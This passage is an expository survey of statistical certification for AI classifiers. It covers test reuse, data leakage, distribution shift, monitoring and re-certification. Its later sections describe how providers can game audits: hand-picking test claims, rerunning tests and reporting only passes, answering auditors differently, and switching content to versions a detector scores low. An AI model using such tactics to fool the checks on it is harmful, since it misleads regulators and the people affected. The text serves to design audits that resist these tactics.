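Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy for an authority to collect one good set of labelled claims and test every system on it. They argue that once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the cases leaks into training, which would invalidate the results.

The argument holds for published test sets but is weaker for secret ones. If the agency keeps 1,000 randomly drawn claims secret and uses them only once, the result is as good as one from a fresh sample of the same population. Reusing the claims makes the result less reliable, to a degree that depends on what the developers learn after each attempt.

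Suppose the developers can see the claims but not their true status, and the authority reports the number of errors after each submission. The developers change the classifier's answer on one claim and resubmit it. The error count falls by one if the new answer is right and rises by one if it is wrong. After 1,000 attempts, they know the status of every claim. A program that only looks up these answers would then make no errors and receive a bound of 0.3%.

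Reuse does much less harm if the claims stay secret and the authority reports only a pass or a failure. If it allows five attempts, each new version can depend only on the fact that the earlier ones failed, so there are just five possible versions. The usual correction for choosing among five raises the bound for 30 errors from 4.05% to 4.5%. If the authority reports error counts instead, each of the 1,001 possible counts could lead to a different next version. Five attempts then allow for about a trillion versions, and correcting for all of them raises the bound to 8.9%. Developers would learn far less from a count than this worst case assumes, but the authority cannot measure how much they learn.

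Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's advice to use fresh cases after every failure is therefore stricter than necessary for an authority that fixes the number of attempts in advance and does not disclose the counts.

A provider that retrains its model every month has a different problem, because most of its versions may pass. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest testing the versions in order of release, just as Learn-then-Test can test settings in sequence. If the developers learn only that a version passed, the test claims can influence later versions only through that result. The same secret claims can therefore be reused for any number of versions until one fails, as long as the population stays the same.

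Public benchmarks offer some evidence on how much reuse matters. In an experiment that Schweighofer and colleagues mention, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new ImageNet test pictures by the original method, and leading models did worse on them. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures, not to years of reuse, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. These results are reassuring for comparing models but less so for issuing a certificate, which depends on the error rate itself. Academic researchers also had less to gain from exploiting the test set than a company that needs a pass to sell its product.

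Nessler and colleagues accept benchmarks for comparing training methods, but shared cases also help a buyer compare finished products. Suppose one classifier makes 30 errors on 1,000 claims and another makes 20. If they were tested on separate samples, two equally good classifiers would show a gap at least this large in the second's favour about 8% of the time. If both classified the same claims, and the second was wrong only where the first was too, all ten claims on which they differ would favour the second. Equally good classifiers would split that way about one time in a thousand. Shared cases also spread the cost of labelling over many providers and let outsiders repeat a published result. A buyer could sensibly use a benchmark to choose a product, then certify it on fresh random claims from the buyer's own population.

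### Why rules about training data are not enough

Legislators often ask for representative training data. Nessler and colleagues, writing about the 2023 draft of the AI Act, object that a representative training set does not guarantee a fair or accurate model, because some examples affect the result more than others. Some training methods deliberately give certain examples more weight. Developers also have good reasons to depart from the real proportions. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, a representative set of 1,000 training claims contains about 20 frauds, and a classifier may learn more from a set in which half the claims are fraudulent.

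Wiesbrock, by contrast, wants training data to meet the same standard as test data, because unbalanced data can cause systematic errors. A test on random cases will reveal such errors if they are common enough, so the disagreement matters most when the errors are too rare for the test to detect. If the agency's 100 minority claims include only two frauds, for example, the test cannot put a useful limit on the miss rate for that group. An auditor who inspects the training data might still discover that it contained no frauds from this minority, which the test could not show.

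So the argument shows that training-data rules cannot substitute for a test. It does not support the stronger claim of Nessler and colleagues that restrictions on the training set are "at best futile". All three also co-wrote the 2025 white paper, which includes the composition of the data in its audits and calls it "an illusion" that performance tests alone could determine a system's quality.

Developers can also meet a requirement to document their data without drawing a random sample. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, calls for developers to justify their training and test data by the inputs they expect in operation, and to show that the data sufficiently span the application domain. Data can span the domain in the wrong proportions, as they did for both of Wiesbrock's testers, who had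 plenty of cats and dogs.

### What TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue since 2019 and now bases it on functional trustworthiness. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first edition, which covered supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in uses where errors do limited harm. The 2025 white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues describes the second edition and lists typical mistakes from the company's audits.

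Several problems concern the domain in which a system is meant to operate. Developers of one system intended it for all of Europe but trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other developers left out technical details of how they recorded their data. Some simulated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

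The most varied problem is leakage, in which a model benefits during testing from information that it will not have in use. Leakage can begin when developers collect the data. The same case may appear in both the training data and the test data. Or, if recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its audio and recordings of another come from a website that does not, a model can learn to tell the species apart by the compression. In a benefits agency, a field such as "payment suspended" would cause leakage if staff fill it in only after they suspect fraud.

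The first version of CheXNet, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, used 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and its developers assigned 80% of the images at random to training and 20% to validation. If a given image in the validation set comes from a patient with four images, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the model memorised features of individual patients, and that performance fell when a later revision kept each patient's images in the same set.

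Leakage can also begin in pre-processing. The auditors met developers who selected or rescaled features using the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. Suppose an agency has 100 claims, half of them fraudulent, and 1,000 yes-or-no fields that have nothing to do with fraud. The field that best matches the fraud labels will agree with about 66 of them by luck. If the agency picks this field before setting aside test claims, the field will look about 66% accurate on those claims too, but it will be right half the time on new ones. Random splits also cause leakage when cases have an order in time, because the model can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. A split can also put frames from the same video in both the training and test sets.

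The auditors also found neglected biases. Some developers saw that a model failed systematically on unusual cases but ignored this because its overall score seemed good enough. Others had too few cases from certain groups. The auditors keep a list of common biases, and the provider has to investigate each one that applies, with measurements where possible. Removing a protected characteristic such as gender from the data isn't enough, because other features often reveal it.

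Many of the statistical mistakes were basic, such as test sets too small to support a conclusion, or no significance test at all. The auditors use the exact binomial test for error counts. If a system must be right in at least 90% of cases, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough, because a system that only just missed the standard would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, that figure drops to 3.2% and the system passes. The corresponding 95% upper confidence bounds on the error rate are 11.5% and 9.6%.

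The list of mistakes is useful as a checklist, but it can't show how common they are. Schweighofer and colleagues say only that it comes from "several" audits, and they do not name the systems, give measured results or say how often each mistake occurred. At least one later inspection is public. The press release *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that TÜV AUSTRIA and its joint venture TRUSTIFAI inspected a system that detects wear from sediment in hydroelectric turbines. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, add that outsiders cannot apply the catalogue because its full text is not public. They tried the Fraunhofer catalogue instead, on an open-source program for recognising emotions in faces, and found it well structured but slow to use.

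### Several cases from one person

Keeping each patient's images together prevents leakage, but it leaves a second problem inside the test set. If a classifier misreads one image of a patient, it will probably misread others, so each further image adds less information than a new patient would. The standard formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between errors on two cases from the same person. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the classifier is always right or always wrong about all of a person's cases.

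Suppose the agency's 1,000 claims came from 200 people with five claims each. The table reduces the 30 errors in proportion to the sample size and gives the bound at 95% confidence. The bounds are approximate when ρ is between 0 and 1.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | Equivalent errors | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 4.05% |
| 0.25 | 500 | 15 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 10 | 5.0% |
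| 1 | 200 | 6 | 5.8% |

Large clusters reduce the effective sample more, even when the correlation within them is weak. If the claims came from ten district offices, 100 from each, a correlation of only 0.05 would reduce the effective sample to 168 and raise the bound to about 6.2%. Such a correlation could arise if each office fills in forms in its own way.

The agency avoids the problem by drawing claims one at a time from the full register. The draws are independent even if many people have filed several claims, and a sample of 1,000 from several hundred thousand will rarely include two claims from the same person. The problem arises when someone picks a few people or offices and takes all their claims, which is how many medical datasets are built.

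A provider with such a dataset can still get a valid bound if it chose the people at random. It treats each person as a single case, with a loss equal to the share of that person's claims that the classifier got wrong. Hoeffding's inequality and the betting bound both apply to losses between 0 and 1, and neither requires an estimate of ρ. For 200 people with an average loss of 3%, Hoeffding's bound is 11.7%, and a betting bound would usually be tighter. Both methods bound the average over people, so a person with ten claims counts no more than a person with one. A certificate that covers claims must bound the average over claims, which equals the average over people only when everyone has the same number of claims or when the error rate does not depend on how many a person files.

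## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

The agency's certificate covers claims filed between January and June 2026, but the agency wants to keep using version 4 after June. The bound applies to later claims only if they come from the same population and the classifier is unchanged. A distribution shift is a difference between the population that was sampled and the one the system is used on.

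### How the error rate can rise

The mix of claims can change. In the earlier example, the error rates of 2% for online claims and 12% for paper claims average 3% when 10% of claims arrive on paper. If the agency's website fails for some weeks and the paper share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 5%, even though the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of claim.

The correct answers can change while the claims look the same. Suppose that from July a new rule counts rent from a lodger as income. A form that leaves out the rent is correct in June but wrong in July, and version 4 treats it the same way in both months. If the rule changes the correct answer for 2% of claims, the error rate could rise from 3% to 5%.

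People might also adapt to the classifier. For example, fraudsters could learn that version 4 is more likely to flag claims with new bank accounts and start using old ones. In the agency's test, the classifier flagged 20 honest claims and missed 10 of 20 frauds. If it still flagged 20 honest claims but now missed all 20 frauds, it would make 40 errors per 1,000 claims, or 4%. The 4.1% certificate would still be true even though the classifier caught no fraud, and only a separate bound on misses would have become false.

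Finally, the developers may replace version 4 with a version that nobody has tested.

*A9/2020* (2020), a circular from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to local councils, describes a 2019 pilot in which 16 councils reviewed housing benefit claims that a risk model had scored. The reviews changed the benefit in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk ones, and DWP extended the scheme to other councils. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that reviewers then found 37% of flagged claims to be wrong in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. The share of mistaken flags had therefore risen from 36% among the pilot's high-risk cases to between 63% and 66%. The tool does not use machine learning, but a certificate for it would work in the same way.

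Slow drift is a poor explanation, because the rate jumped straight after the pilot and then barely changed. The 16 pilot councils may not have resembled the rest of the country, and the pandemic began between the pilot and the later figures. DWP also let councils skip claims they had reviewed in the past year and move on to lower-scoring ones, so the reviews may have changed which claims were left. The published figures can't separate these causes. A bound from the pilot would have covered only the kinds of claims that the pilot councils reviewed in 2019.

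A shift can also change which groups are most affected by errors. Amsterdam trained a welfare model on past investigations, where more than half of the cases were labelled as worth investigating. Its caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. The city reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared in tests. In a live pilot in 2023, however, Dutch citizens were wrongly flagged more often than non-citizens, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and overall performance got worse. The city shelved the model that November.

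### Adding a margin for shift

The simplest correction uses the total variation distance between the old population P and the new one Q:

Δ = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of claims with their true status

The claims that version 4 gets wrong are one such set, so their share can't grow by more than Δ. If B is a valid bound for the old population, then with the same confidence

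L_Q(h) ≤ B + Δ

If the agency must stay below 5%, its bound of 4.05% leaves room for a Δ of 0.95 percentage points. Adding Δ to the bound covers every kind of shift, so the corrected bound is very cautious. For example, if the paper share rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, Δ is 20 percentage points and the corrected bound is about 24%, while the true error rate is 5%.

The correction needs an upper limit on Δ, which the agency can rarely establish. Unlabelled claims can provide a lower limit, since a 20-point rise in the paper share proves that Δ is at least 20 points. Finding that other statistics haven't changed doesn't provide an upper limit, because the claims may differ in some respect that nobody measured. Comparing the claims directly doesn't help either. If nearly every claim is unique, even two samples from the same population have almost no claims in common and look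 completely different. A change in the correct answers, such as the lodger rule, can't be detected from unlabelled claims. If the agency had enough new labelled claims to study Δ, it could use them to measure the new error rate instead.

### Reweighting, and refusing to certify

A tighter correction is possible under covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case and its correct answer does not. Each old case then receives a weight:

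w(x) = (share of cases like x in the new population) / (share in the old one)

Suppose the agency's 1,000 claims included 900 online claims with 18 errors and 100 paper claims with 12. When the paper share rises to 30%, each paper claim gets a weight of 3 and each online claim a weight of 0.78. The 30 errors now count as 50, which gives the correct rate of 5%. The exact 97.5% bounds for the two groups are 3.1% and 20%, and combining them in the new proportions gives a 95% bound of 8.2%. This is much lower than 24%, but twice the original bound, because only 100 paper claims now determine most of the result.

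The weights may still be wrong. The extra paper claims would come from people who normally file online, and the classifier might do better or worse on them than on the usual paper claims.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that can decline to issue a certificate for a system that passes some cases to people. When the system is used on a new population, it must decide at least a given share of cases itself, and at most a given share of those decisions may be wrong. The method uses labelled cases from the old population and unlabelled cases from the new one.

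1. Before seeing the data, divide the cases into groups, and assume that all cases in a group have the same weight.
2. Estimate the weights from one part of the data.
3. For each possible cut-off, use other labelled cases to test whether the weighted error rate meets the limit, with a margin for mistakes in the weights.
4. Use other unlabelled cases to test whether the system decides enough of the new population.
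5. Certify a cut-off that passes both tests. If there is none, refuse.

Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 settings, repeating each at least 1,000 times. A violation is a run in which a method approved a cut-off that broke either limit.

| Method | Settings with a certificate | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with margin | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 190,914 |
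| No test of the minimum share decided | 112 | 107,157 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 |
| Worst case over possible shifts | 0 | 0 |

The three methods with violations don't guarantee both limits under shift, so the violation counts show what happens when someone relies on them for that guarantee. The method with estimated weights was safe but nearly useless at these sample sizes. In one setting, it needed about a million cases to certify reliably, 64 times as many as when the weights were known.

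In a test on real data, two language models answered questions about news articles after calibration on another question set. Certification required at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% of questions answered. The method refused to certify in all 2,000 runs. A later check against the correct answers suggested that this was right, since the two models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions within the error limit. Taking the estimates at face value would have approved the weaker model in 99.9% of runs, with an error rate of about 28%. However, the refusals are weak evidence that the method can tell good systems from bad ones, because it also refused in most of the simulated settings that were certifiable with known weights.

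Liu and colleagues also prove that knowing only a fixed upper bound on the weights is not enough, so some further structure is necessary. With that bound alone, no valid method can reliably certify every system that meets the limits by a margin, however large the samples. They also constructed shifts that made error-prone cases more common within each group. Their own method could not detect these shifts and issued false certificates.

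### Fresh samples in every period

The agency can avoid modelling the shift by drawing new random claims and labelling them. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tests this idea on power grids. Grid operators must check whether the network would survive the loss of any single line. Simulating every loss exactly is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which to skip. The method draws a random sample of possible losses in each control window, simulates them exactly, and uses the exact binomial bound to set the cut-off for skipping the rest.

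The experiments used three public grid models. The target was for at most 15% of the skipped line losses to overload another line, with 90% confidence in each window. When the cut-off came from old data, the overload rate reached 50% to 86% on two of the grids. With fresh audits, the rate exceeded 15% in 5.8% of 1,360 windows on one grid and in none of the 5,160 windows on the other two, which is within the 10% of windows that the method permits.

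Manoharan also tested a shift caused by the system itself, by introducing a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible line losses. Demand stayed the same, but the share of line losses that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Under the old cut-off, 16.6% of skipped losses were unsafe. The audited method kept this share at 4.3%, but it had to simulate 84% of the losses exactly, which increased computing time. If a window is too small for a useful audit, the method simulates every loss in it. A 5% limit at 90% confidence requires at least 45 audited cases with no overload.

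A grid operator can get the right answers before acting because an exact simulation takes about 12 milliseconds, but a benefits agency has to pay an investigator and wait for them. According to DWP's *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025), councils received £26.44 for each full review of a claim in the year to March 2026. An earlier rate of £21.43 assumed that a review took 57 minutes. For the agency, the table uses the newer rate and the 57-minute assumption, with a classifier whose true error rate is 3% and a limit of 5%.

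| Claims per month | Bound if 3% are wrong | Chance of meeting the limit | Staff hours | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.8% | 28% | 190 | £5,288 |
| 500 | 4.6% | 67% | 475 | £13,220 |
| 1,000 | 4.05% | 94% | 950 | £26,440 |

The largest sample means labelling 12,000 claims a year, which costs about £317,000, and a fraud investigation may well cost more than a benefit review. For comparison, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* used about 12,900 randomly chosen claims to measure fraud and error across all the benefits it covered in the year to March 2025. A smaller agency could label 250 claims a month and pool four months, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

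A less demanding check is to compare the system with chance. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that DWP compared a model for Universal Credit advances with a randomised control group and found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. The comparison shows that the model still works, but does not put an upper bound on its error rate.

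### Looking at the results many times

If the agency issues a certificate every month, and each has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year is 46%. Manoharan's first remedy is to divide δ, here 5%, by the number of periods. For twelve months, this raises the bound for 30 errors in 1,000 claims from 4.05% to about 4.7%.

The agency may also want to check the results after every investigation and stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The exact bound doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance to stop when the count happens to be low. A confidence sequence allows it by giving a bound after each case, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, however often anyone checks. Manoharan mentions confidence sequences as a way to avoid dividing δ.

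The betting method provides such a sequence, because its 5% limit on the chance of a 20-fold gain applies throughout the game. To test an error rate of 5%, each correct decision can multiply the stake by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, and each error by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. After 970 correct decisions and 30 errors, the stake has grown 132-fold. The agency can therefore rule out an error rate of 5%, and with a true rate of 3% it could typically have stopped after roughly 600 claims. The bound is looser in return, since bets of this kind would give about 4.5% after 1,000 claims, compared with 4.05% if the agency checked the results only once.

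A confidence sequence does not solve the problem of shift. If version 4 errs on 3% of claims for ten months and on 8% for the next two, its average error rate for the year is 3.8%, and a sequence that pools the whole year could stay below 5%. The agency needs to start a new sequence for each period whose error rate it wants to know.

### Labels that arrive late

Even a monthly audit measures past decisions, because reviewing cases takes time. For one set of official estimates, DWP's *Background information and methodology note* gives a sampling period of July 2024 to August 2025 and a review period that started and ended two months later. A case's first label can also change. When a claimant doesn't supply evidence and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud. It looks at the case again after four months, according to the next edition of *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. On a similar timetable,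 the agency would have most labels for January's claims in March and the last ones in July.

The agency does not have to wait until July to publish a bound. It can count the open cases as errors at first, as it does with claims that investigators cannot resolve, and recalculate the bound when the last labels arrive. The provisional bound can never be lower than the final one, so the agency can publish both without dividing δ between them. Assuming that the open cases are fraudulent would be less safe, because it would count every flag among them as correct.

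In the meantime, the agency can monitor figures that don't require labels. If the share of flagged claims doubles from 3% to 6%, an early audit makes sense, although the increase alone can't show whether the additional flags are mistakes.

### When the system changes

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a legally new one and triggers a new assessment. Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed from the start do not trigger a new assessment.

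Ferrario uses the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority to examine when an updated system is still the same system. After an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define working properly, and how well it meets them. By this standard, the hospital's system is probably no longer the same, unless the provider had planned the changes in advance.

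This criterion helps to decide who must seek a new approval, but the agency can't use it to decide whether to reuse its old evidence. The criterion requires accuracy, among other things, to stay the same, so someone must measure the new version's accuracy before calling it the same system. The legal test has a similar gap, since a planned monthly retraining may produce a worse classifier while leaving the system legally unchanged.

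For a certificate, the useful question is how often the two versions decide differently:

L(new) ≤ L(old) + P(the new version decides differently from the old one)

The agency doesn't need labels to measure how often two versions of the system disagree. Suppose it runs versions 4 and 5 on 100,000 random claims from the certified period, and they disagree on 200. With 99% confidence, they disagree on at most 0.24% of claims. Adding this to version 4's bound of 4.05% gives version 5 a bound of about 4.3%. Confidence in the new bound is 94%, because the 5% and 1% chances that the two original bounds are wrong add up. If the versions disagree on 5% of claims, the new bound is too high to be useful. Investigators can then label a random sample of the disagreements to find out which version is better, since exactly one version is right in each. These methods apply only to the population already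 certified, so a new version used on a new population needs a new test.

The same comparison works for two copies of a system in use at the same time, such as one classifier with different settings in two offices. Ferrario points out that the Act has no criterion of its own for when two such copies count as the same system.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Random sampling measures how often errors occur among the claims people file, but an attacker looks for claims on which the classifier fails, however rare they are. Suppose version 4 clears any claim that contains a certain odd phrase, and nobody used the phrase before July. The 4.1% certificate is true, and the sample could not have revealed the weakness. Once the phrase circulates online, fraudsters can use it.

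*PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) extends certificates to image classifiers under attack. It defines adversarial risk as the probability that a classifier gets an original image right and its altered version wrong. An attack has settings, such as the step size in its search for a damaging alteration. Because the attacker chooses these settings, PROSAC has to show that the risk is below the limit at every setting on a list, whereas Learn-then-Test needs to find only one setting that works, since the provider chooses it. To save time, PROSAC uses a search algorithm to look for the most dangerous settings instead of trying them all.

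The certificate assumes that the original images are an i.i.d. sample and that the attacker uses a named method with a fixed limit on how much it may alter each image. The guarantee doesn't cover stronger attacks invented later. Assuming small changes is more reasonable for pictures than for benefit claims, since a fraudster can rewrite any field that the agency doesn't verify. The adversarial risk also excludes images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so a bound on all errors under attack has to add the ordinary error bound.

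Fresh random audits can detect manipulated claims only after people start filing them, and only if the claims are common enough. If one claim in 2,000 is manipulated, a monthly sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 61% of the time.

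## Checking a certificate that the provider has an interest in

Suppose a software company develops the fraud classifier, tests it on 1,000 claims and sends the agency a certificate of 4.1%. The agency can easily recalculate the bound from the 30 reported errors, but the company wants the contract. If the classifier's true error rate is 6%, the company would have to hide about 30 of the 60 expected errors to get this result. It could leave out difficult claims, use claims that its developers already knew, or change some labels. It could also test a better model than the one it delivers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers have a reason to do this when the better model costs more to run. Or the company could repeat the test on new samples until one produces few enough errors.

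An outsider has to verify that the sample was random and that the developers had not seen it, that the labels were assigned honestly, that the tested classifier is the one in use, and that the provider did not pick the reported result from many.

### Three ways to organise the test

If the company tests alone, the agency can check the arithmetic, ask for the claims and reinvestigate some of them, but it can do little else. If the company changed 30 labels, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 claims would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But investigators sometimes disagree in good faith, so one discrepancy is weak evidence that the company changed a label. Reinvestigation also can't show that the company left out difficult claims or discarded earlier tests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible,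 partly because companies rarely share the results.

An auditor with query access sends cases to the company's system and receives its decisions. The auditor controls the cases and the labels, but the company may recognise the auditor's requests and treat them differently. The auditor also needs realistic claims, and those in a public dataset may not resemble the agency's.

In the third arrangement, the auditor draws a random sample of claims from the agency's register after the classifier has decided them, and has investigators establish their true status. The decisions were already on file before the draw, so nobody could have given these claims special treatment. Before launch, the agency can get the same evidence from a trial run in which the classifier decides real claims but staff ignore its decisions.

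The table shows whether each arrangement prevents or detects a problem.

| Problem | Company tests alone | Auditor queries the system | Auditor draws and labels decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked or familiar claims | No | Yes, if the auditor has random, unpublished claims | Yes |
| False labels | Partly, by reinvestigation | Yes | Yes |
| A different classifier in use | No | Only by comparison with ordinary decisions | Yes |
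| Unreported failures | No | Only this auditor's own tests | Only this auditor's own tests |

Sampling claims that have already been decided also tests everything around the model. A scanner that misreads paper forms, for example, causes errors that a test of the model alone would miss. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

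### Repeated attempts

Suppose the limit is 5% and the classifier's true error rate is exactly 5%. Each test on fresh claims then has a 5% chance of a false pass, and 14 independent tests have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of producing at least one. If the company publishes only the test that the classifier passed, the certificate looks the same as one based on a single test.

Small tests are the easiest to repeat. A classifier can meet a 5% limit by deciding 59 claims without an error, so 14 such tests need only 826 claims. A classifier with a true error rate of 6% would pass such a test 2.6% of the time, so it would have an even chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts. In a test on 1,000 claims, which allows at most 38 errors, the same classifier would pass about 0.1% of the time and need about 600 attempts for an even chance. A large minimum sample therefore protects an authority against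 repeated attempts to certify clearly inadequate systems, but not systems right at the limit.

A public register of tests helps the authority detect selective reporting. Before each test, the provider enters the version, the population, the number of claims and the limit. Afterwards it enters the result, even if the system failed. Medical journals require similar registration for clinical trials. If the register lists 14 attempts, the authority can apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the bound for 30 errors from 4.05% to about 4.8%.

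The register doesn't show tests that the provider never entered. The authority should therefore accept only registered tests, run on claims that someone other than the provider draws after registration. Unregistered tests then do no harm, because a lucky result on other claims doesn't make a lucky result on the official sample more likely.

AI companies already select results in this way on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants before one release of its Llama 4 models.

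Outsiders rarely know the number of attempts, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published result could survive. The same calculation works for certificates. With a 5% limit, 30 errors on 1,000 claims give a p-value of about 0.0013, as in the Learn-then-Test example, so the result would still pass after a Bonferroni correction for almost 40 attempts. A classifier with 38 errors would pass only if this was the first attempt. An authority without a reliable register could calculate this number for each certificate and consider whether the provider might have made that many attempts.

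The correction can be smaller when a company tests related variants on the same questions, because the variants tend to fail on the same questions. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider can't measure how similar the hidden variants were, so the method gives a range of answers for different degrees of similarity. Retesting one classifier on fresh random claims creates no such overlap, so every attempt counts in full.

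Some leads are too small to be statistically significant even if the company made only one attempt and so had none to hide. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 pairs of adjacent models they checked on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Different answers for auditors

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

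In an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a provider can hide a difference of one percentage point between the groups' rates of favourable decisions by changing two answers. An error rate is harder to fake. The provider can narrow a gap between groups without knowing which decisions are right, but to reduce the number of errors it has to find the right answers. For benefit claims, it would have to investigate the auditor's cases itself or send them to a better model.

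Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the audit among other cases:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its answer to every case and commits to these answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval keeps the provider from learning which cases these are.
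4. The selection includes some check cases for which the auditor already knows the system's ordinary answers. A difference reveals manipulation.

If the provider has falsified a share f of its answers and can't tell which cases are checks, k check cases will reveal the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 3% of answers falsified, 100 check cases would give a 95% chance of detection.

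In calculations for COMPAS with 50 check cases, keeping the audit cases secret from the provider raised the chance of detecting a concealed racial gap from 68% to 90%. For a hate speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. Much of this improvement comes from how much of the gap the provider has to hide in each scenario. The permitted gap was half the true gap, so a provider that knew the audit cases had to hide only half of it. The calculations assume that a provider without this knowledge removes the whole gap, which means changing twice the share of answers. A provider willing to take a greater risk of failing the audit could change fewer.

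The protocol also relies on a candidate set that resembles the real population. The agency can avoid both problems more simply by sampling claims that the classifier has already decided.

### Better scores without less harm

Even if the sample and the answers are honest, a company may be able to improve the measured number without improving what the regulator cares about. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for online platforms. Regulators in the UK and the EU increasingly treat these platforms' safety metrics as evidence of compliance.

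In one model, a platform chooses what to recommend, and a detector scores every item between 0 and 1 for harmfulness. The regulator accepts the platform if the average score is at most a limit τ. The same content can exist in several versions, with different captions or wording, and the detector may score them differently. For example, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in an altered one. If τ is 0.20, the platform can pass by recommending only the altered version, although everything it recommends is harmful.

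As a remedy, the auditor publishes in advance which versions count as equivalent and gives each of them the highest score in its group. Both versions in the example now score 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching. Burnat and Davidson prove that

harmful share of recommendations ≤ (average corrected score) / α + η

Here α is the lowest corrected score of any harmful group, and η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that the auditor has misclassified as harmful or harmless. Every harmful recommendation that the auditor has classified correctly adds at least α to the total score, so the average can be low only if there are few of them. With τ = 0.20, α = 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful.

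Burnat and Davidson call this a certificate, but it differs from a risk certificate because it has no confidence level by default and holds for every choice the platform might make among the listed versions. It also takes the average score as known, so an auditor who estimated that average from a sample would have to add a statistical bound.

A test of the remedy used 500 randomly generated catalogues, each with five harmful and five harmless groups. The simulated platform maximised its own benefit, such as viewing time, under a limit of 0.20. With the detector's original scores, everything the platform recommended was harmful. With the corrected scores, the harmful share averaged 11.6%. Giving each version its group's average score instead of the highest produced a harmful share of 26.6%. The corrected scores also reduced the platform's benefit from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would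 have a reason to oppose them.

These figures are weak evidence of how much real platforms could gain from switching versions, because every harmful group in the simulation had a low-scoring version that was set to be slightly more profitable than the original. In another example, Burnat and Davidson used real test sentences from a public hate speech collection but invented the scores, and the harmful share fell from 47.2% to 17.2%.

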